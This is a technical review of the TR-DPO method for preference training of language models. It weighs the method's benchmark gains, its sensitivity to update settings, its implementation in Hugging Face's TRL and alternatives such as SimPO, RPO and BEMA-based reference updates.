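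*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares four authors with the TR-DPO paper, compared a range of preference losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO. It tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. With this equal tuning, many of the advantages over DPO that earlier papers had reported disappeared. The Llama 3 comparison for TR-DPO did not tune both methods this way.

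The choice of α and τ also favours the TR versions on AlpacaEval 2, because the paper scores its sweep on that benchmark, and α = 0.8 and τ = 32 do best for both DPO and IPO. Choosing settings on the test set exaggerates the gains, but probably not by much here, since TR-IPO's score rises almost steadily from 15.1 at α = 0.1 to 29.5 at α = 0.8, and chance is unlikely to explain that. The same settings do poorly for KTO, whose score in the sweep reaches 20.7 at α = 0.6 and again at τ = 256. The paper shows no such sweep for Arena-Hard, so the smaller gains there are probably a fairer estimate.

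Longer answers may explain part of the Instruct results. With hard updates, TR-DPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.9 to 47.2, but its length-controlled rate rose only from 40.3 to 42.8, which suggests that its answers had become longer. Arena-Hard does not correct for length, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours long answers. Style can also affect the score. In one set of runs in *AlphaDPO*, adjusting for style lowered plain DPO's Arena-Hard score from 33.9 to 26.1. The TR-DPO paper gives no style-controlled scores.

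The TR-DPO paper takes its baselines from the SimPO paper but leaves SimPO out of its table. On the Base model, TR-DPO and TR-IPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lose to it on Arena-Hard. On the Instruct model, SimPO is about a point ahead of the best TR version on AlpacaEval 2 and about a point behind on Arena-Hard. Overall, the TR versions perform about as well as SimPO, which doesn't need a second model in memory.

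Updating the reference model makes little difference to general ability on tests with fixed answers. On MixEval, a mixture of questions on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, every TR version's average is within 0.9 points of its base method's. Scores on single tasks differ much more, in both directions. On the Base model, soft TR-IPO scores 82.7 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where IPO scores 64.0, but 50.0 on the harder MATH, where IPO scores 66.8. Reference updates also do not protect against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give answers it should refuse. For every training method, the GPTFuzz attack succeeded at least 94% of the time with its single best template, and the ReNeLLM attack succeeded every time.

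### Quality at the same distance from the SFT model

Hard updates loosen the constraint on the policy much as a smaller β would, so a developer might simply lower β instead. To address this alternative, the authors trained the plain and TR versions of all three methods on Anthropic-HH with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using several values of β, and measured each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. GPT-4 then rated the responses to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on coherence, correctness, level of detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

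Close to the SFT model, the plain and TR versions get similar average ratings. Further away, ratings start to fall for the plain methods but continue to rise for the TR versions, which reach a higher peak. For example, plain DPO at β = 0.01 is about as far from the SFT model as TR-DPO at β = 0.03 but gets lower ratings. The differences are fractions of a point, as all the averages for DPO and TR-DPO lie between about 6.3 and 7.1.

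This is the right kind of comparison for the question, and for this model and dataset it answers the simplest form of the objection. Lowering β moved plain DPO just as far from the SFT model, but the resulting policy was worse. However, the evidence is narrow. The authors picked α = 0.6 and τ = 512 because those settings had already done significantly better on the same ratings. They also kept the learning rate fixed, although plain DPO at a very low β might need a different one. They did not repeat the comparison on Llama 3, where the gains were largest and the updates far more frequent.

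TR-DPO can also overoptimize. At β = 0.01, the soft-update model produced unusually long responses because it had begun to repeat words. This result comes from a plot of response length that extends to a KL divergence of 0.7. The plot of ratings stops at 0.4 and includes plain DPO at β = 0.01 but neither TR version at that value. Reference updates therefore seem to delay overoptimization rather than prevent it. At most other settings, TR-DPO's responses were shorter than plain DPO's at a similar KL divergence, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain its higher ratings on this task.

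The authors also tracked the probability of the training responses in the two settings with matching KL divergence. Both chosen and rejected responses kept more probability under TR-DPO than under plain DPO. They infer that less probability moved to out-of-domain responses under TR-DPO, and that preventing this movement matters more for quality than making rejected responses unlikely. Of the paper's results, this one fits their hypothesis best. However, the average log-probabilities are below −125, so these exact texts have almost no probability under any of the models. They are at best a sample of the region the data cover, and the curves do not show where the remaining probability went or whether its movement caused the lower ratings.

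### Sensitivity to α and τ

The TR versions need careful tuning. In the sweep on Anthropic-HH with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the percentages of wins and losses against the base method were:

| Setting | TR-DPO | TR-IPO | TR-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 40.0 to 37.8 | 40.0 to 35.2 | 11.0 to 78.6 |
| α = 0.6 | 42.4 to 32.4 | 43.2 to 34.4 | 37.4 to 34.4 |
| α = 0.8 | 39.2 to 41.6 | 34.2 to 47.8 | 6.0 to 86.0 |
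| τ = 64 | 29.6 to 51.0 | 31.2 to 53.0 | 2.6 to 88.0 |
| τ = 512 | 41.8 to 34.2 | 45.4 to 32.2 | 40.4 to 33.6 |
| τ = 1,024 | 42.8 to 34.6 | 43.4 to 35.8 | 11.8 to 79.0 |

TR-DPO and TR-IPO work across a fairly wide range of update settings but fail when updates are very frequent. TR-KTO beats plain KTO in only 3 of the 13 settings in the full sweep, and most of its losses are by a wide margin. The paper says that TR methods "consistently outperform baseline counterparts across a range of configurations", which is not true of TR-KTO.

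It is hard to believe that the update caused some of the TR-KTO collapses. At τ = 1,024, the run is plain KTO for the first 1,024 of its 1,256 steps, then has a single reset, when the learning rate is down to about a fifth of its peak. It is not clear how one reset this late could turn an even contest into a 79% to 12% defeat, especially since the τ = 512 run also resets at that step, and once before it, yet does well. GPT-4's ratings on the 150 provocative prompts show no comparable collapse for the τ = 1,024 run. A failed run or a mistake in the pairwise evaluation is at least as likely as a real effect, and either would cast some doubt on the neighbouring results.

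Good settings for one model can be bad for another. On TL;DR, TR-DPO at α = 0.8 lost to plain DPO by 377 comparisons to 95, yet α = 0.8 was the best soft setting for TR-DPO on the Llama 3 Base model. With hard updates, τ = 64 made Pythia clearly worse on both tasks, while Llama 3 did best with even more frequent updates, at τ = 32. The number of resets does not explain this difference. Pythia had 19 resets on the dialogue data at τ = 64, while Llama 3 had 29 at τ = 16 and still scored 26.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Developers using TR-DPO therefore have to tune α or τ for each new model and dataset. A fair test would give plain DPO as many trials over β and the learning rate.

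## Adoption in software and evidence from later research

Tuning may also explain why TR-DPO's reported advantage shrank between versions of the paper. The first version, which Gorbatovski and colleagues posted on 15 April 2024, covered only DPO and reported a gain of up to 19%. That figure is again wins minus losses, since TR-DPO won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 30.4% with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic-HH. In the final version, from February 2025, the lead on the same model and dataset is 10.0 points at α = 0.6. At τ = 512, it is 3.0 points in one table and 7.6 in another.

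The authors halved β between the two versions, from 0.1 to 0.05, which lets plain DPO move further from the SFT model. At β = 0.1, TR-DPO's KL divergence from the SFT model was more than twice plain DPO's at α = 0.6 and τ = 512, so the first version compared policies at very different distances from that model. We would expect a smaller lead at the lower β if part of the original gain came from a looser constraint, though ordinary variation between runs could also produce it.

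In the first version, Gorbatovski and colleagues also scored responses with a reward model, but these scores agree poorly with GPT-4's later judgments. On Reddit summaries, plain DPO had an average reward of 0.129, while TR-DPO averaged 0.325 at α = 0.8 and 0.381 at τ = 64. In the final version, GPT-4 clearly preferred plain DPO to both. The change in β makes this comparison less reliable, but a developer who tuned α and τ by reward score alone could easily pick a harmful setting. At τ = 512, where the summarisation run resets the reference model only once, late in training, the KL divergence was 0.716, slightly above plain DPO's 0.699.

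The first version of the paper ended with plans to try IPO and KTO and to compare TR-DPO with learning-rate schedules that restart at a high value. The final version includes the IPO and KTO experiments. The comparison with learning-rate schedules would be informative because a restart makes the weight updates larger again without changing the reference model.

### Reference updates in TRL

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on preferences and rewards, has offered TR-DPO's reference updates since 2024 through the option `sync_ref_model`, which is off by default. *DPO Trainer*, TRL's manual page for DPO, still documented the option in August 2026.

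In the paper, α and τ belong to separate rules, but TRL applies them together. In Hugging Face's 2025 source code, the library checks after each training step whether the step number is a multiple of τ. If it is, the library applies the soft-update formula once. At the default values of 0.6 and 512, the reference stays fixed for 512 steps and then moves 60% of the way to the policy. The paper's rules need other values:

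| Rule | `ref_model_mixup_alpha` | `ref_model_sync_steps` |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's soft update, α = 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Paper's hard update, τ = 512 | 1.0 | 512 |
| TRL's default once switched on | 0.6 | 512 |

TRL's default keeps the reference model further behind the policy than either of the paper's update rules. If the policy's weights move steadily, the reference is about 205 steps behind just after the first update, whereas a hard update would leave no lag. Just before the second update, it is about 717 steps behind. On the dialogue data, with the paper's batch size, training includes only two updates, after which the SFT model's weights still make up 16% of the weighted average that forms the reference.

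With these defaults, a run shorter than 512 steps never updates the reference. One pass over UltraFeedback at the paper's batch size takes about 477 steps, so a developer who turned on the option and kept these defaults would get plain DPO while believing it was TR-DPO. With TRL's default settings of eight pairs per GPU and three passes over the data, training on a single GPU would take about 22,900 steps and update the reference 44 times.

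Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of configurations for reproducing published work, gives the TR-DPO paper's setting as α = 0.6 with 512 steps, a combination that matches neither of the paper's update rules. The entry also combines the 19% gain from the paper's first version, which used β = 0.1, with the final version's β of 0.05. It gives no batch size, so one pass over the dialogue data on one GPU would update the reference model 39 times instead of twice.

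The earlier defaults were riskier. In the 2024 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, α was 0.9 and the interval was 64 steps, although the description of the same settings gave 1.0 and 2. Moving the reference 90% of the way every 64 steps is close to a hard update at τ = 64, which did clearly worse than plain DPO on the dialogue data. EasyDeL, another training library, offers the same option with the same defaults. Anyone who was disappointed by TR-DPO with these values may have tested only a setting close to one that did poorly in the paper.

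TRL does not allow reference updates with precomputed reference probabilities, because the probabilities would go out of date. It also disallows updates for most training with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen. In this setup, TRL usually gets the reference's probabilities by switching the adapter off, so there is no separate reference model to update, and changing the frozen weights would also change the policy. A developer can make updates possible by keeping a standalone reference model, but that takes up much of the memory that adapters save.

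Rounding can cause a less visible failure, in which soft updates leave some reference weights unchanged. Developers often store models they are not training, such as the reference model, in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, while Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step at the paper's peak learning rate. If each soft update rounds to the nearest bfloat16 value, then at α = 0.6 such a reference weight does not change until the policy's weight differs from it by about 0.0001, which takes about 100 steps in one direction. At α = 0.1 the difference must reach 0.0006, about as far as the policy's weight could move in the whole run.

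Rounding of this kind would explain the odd KL measurements in the first version of the paper, where soft updates moved the policy less than their short lag implies. This is a conjecture, because the published training settings include Flash Attention 2, which computes with 16-bit numbers, but not the precision of the stored weights. Keeping the reference model in 32-bit format avoids the problem, and TRL does this by default when it loads a model by name.

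TRL also has an experimental update based on BEMA (bias-corrected exponential moving average), which Adam Block and Cyril Zhang proposed in 2025 to make fine-tuning more stable. With the default settings in Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model*, the reference after t steps is

```
θ_ref  =  a · (θ_t − θ_0) + EMA_t          a = (10 + t)^(−0.2)

EMA_t  =  (1 − b) · EMA_prev + b · θ_t     b = (10 + t)^(−0.5)
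```

where θ_t is the policy's weights, θ_0 the starting weights and EMA_prev the average at the previous update. Updates come every 400 steps. An ordinary moving average trails behind the policy, and the first term compensates by adding part of the policy's total movement since the start. If the average begins at the SFT model and the policy drifts steadily, the reference ends up about a third of the way from the SFT model to the policy at each of the first three updates. The SFT model thus remains a partial anchor, whereas a hard update in TR-DPO discards it at the first reset.

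Hugging Face gives no results for DPO with this option, and its instructions conflict. The BEMA page recommends setting the exponent in a to 0 to turn off the correction, but *Callbacks* says this value gives the maximum correction. The formula supports *Callbacks*, since an exponent of 0 makes a always equal to 1.

### Reference updates in online reinforcement learning

Reference updates are also available for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. TRL offers them in its GRPO trainer, and the training library ms-swift has supported them since May 2025. In GRPO, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes it, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward function scores them. Training then makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely, while a KL penalty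 with weight β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Moving the reference is safer with fresh responses, as in the setting Huang and colleagues analysed. If a GRPO policy drifts towards bad responses, training pushes it back, as long as the reward function gives those responses low rewards.

A reset also has a different effect in GRPO, where the reference appears only in the KL penalty. The penalty's gradient is zero when the policy and the reference are the same, so the only effect of a reset is to relax the penalty for a while. In DPO, a reset also increases the gradient from every pair whose margin had grown.

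ProRL (2025), NVIDIA's method for unusually long reinforcement-learning runs, combines periodic reference resets with a KL penalty and a wide range of tasks, so its overall gain does not show how much the resets contributed.

Some other online methods do not use a reference model. Hugging Face's configurations for DAPO and GSPO, two later variants of GRPO, set β to 0, which removes the KL penalty, so updating the reference would have no effect. Both methods still clip the ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the recent version that generated the responses. Clipping limits the incentive to move the policy far in one update, so it is closer to TRPO's trust region than anything in TR-DPO is. The configuration for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, still includes the KL penalty, with β = 0.001.

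### Independent tests and other remedies

Independent tests of TR-DPO appear to be rare. In one, the image-generation work described earlier, hard updates at τ = 32 eventually degraded both the reference and the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a more favourable result for M-DPO, a method for multi-step mathematical problems, which did better with a dynamic reference than with a fixed one. But M-DPO uses new responses from the policy in each round of training, so its result is stronger evidence about the online case than about TR-DPO.

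The survey also states that dynamic reference updates prevent excessive divergence. This is misleading for TR-DPO if divergence means distance from the SFT model, because the updates increased that distance in every setting measured in the first version of the TR-DPO paper.

Several other methods address different problems with a fixed reference. For example, DPO's gradient weight can fall too early when the reference prefers the rejected response. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 5 higher than the chosen one, and training has cut the gap to 2. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but its margin relative to the reference is already +3, so at β = 0.1 the gradient weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43. HyPO (ICLR 2026) ignores the reference on such pairs, which makes the margin −2 and the weight 0.55. A hard update in TR-DPO would raise the weight only to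 0.50.

AlphaDPO uses an implicit reference proportional to (π_θ/π_ref)^α, where α is unrelated to TR-DPO's. This reference favours the chosen response by α times the margin m. Leaving aside adjustments for length and scale, the policy must favour the chosen response by more than αm, a threshold that rises as the margin grows. For a margin of 5 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.5. This resembles a moving reference, but π_ref itself stays fixed, so a developer can still compute its probabilities in advance.

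Another approach is to use several references at once. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes one version, MDPO, which computes a DPO loss against each reference and takes a weighted average. Each loss's gradient points in the same direction, ∇m, so the extra references change only the weight of each pair. With β = 0.05 and equal weights on the references, a pair with margin 40 against the SFT model and 0 against a recent copy of the policy would have a gradient weight of 0.31, between the 0.12 of plain DPO and the 0.50 after a hard update. Adding the SFT model as a second reference would be a simple way to limit how much TR-DPO's resets raise the gradient weight.

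*TPMM-DPO*, which raised the problem of distorted references in iterative DPO, also avoids relying only on the latest model. It merges models from different points in training.

SimPO removes the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and trains toward a minimum gap between them, set to 0.55 in the configuration that Hugging Face lists. On the Llama 3 benchmarks, SimPO did about as well as the TR methods. If dropping the reference works as well as updating it, much of TR-DPO's gain there may come from weakening the tie to the SFT model rather than from finding a better reference. But SimPO also corrects for length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference model.

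A more direct remedy for falling chosen probabilities is to add a small supervised loss on the chosen responses, as RPO (regularized preference optimization) does. Hugging Face lists RPO with β = 0.01 and a weight of 0.005 on the supervised term. If both terms use the log-probability of the whole response, the supervised term's push on the chosen response initially equals DPO's own push of β/2, so training starts by pushing the chosen response up twice as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. RPO works with a fixed reference, so it remains compatible with stored probabilities and ordinary adapters. Comparing it with TR-DPO at the same KL divergence would show whether moving the reference has any benefit that the supervised loss does not.
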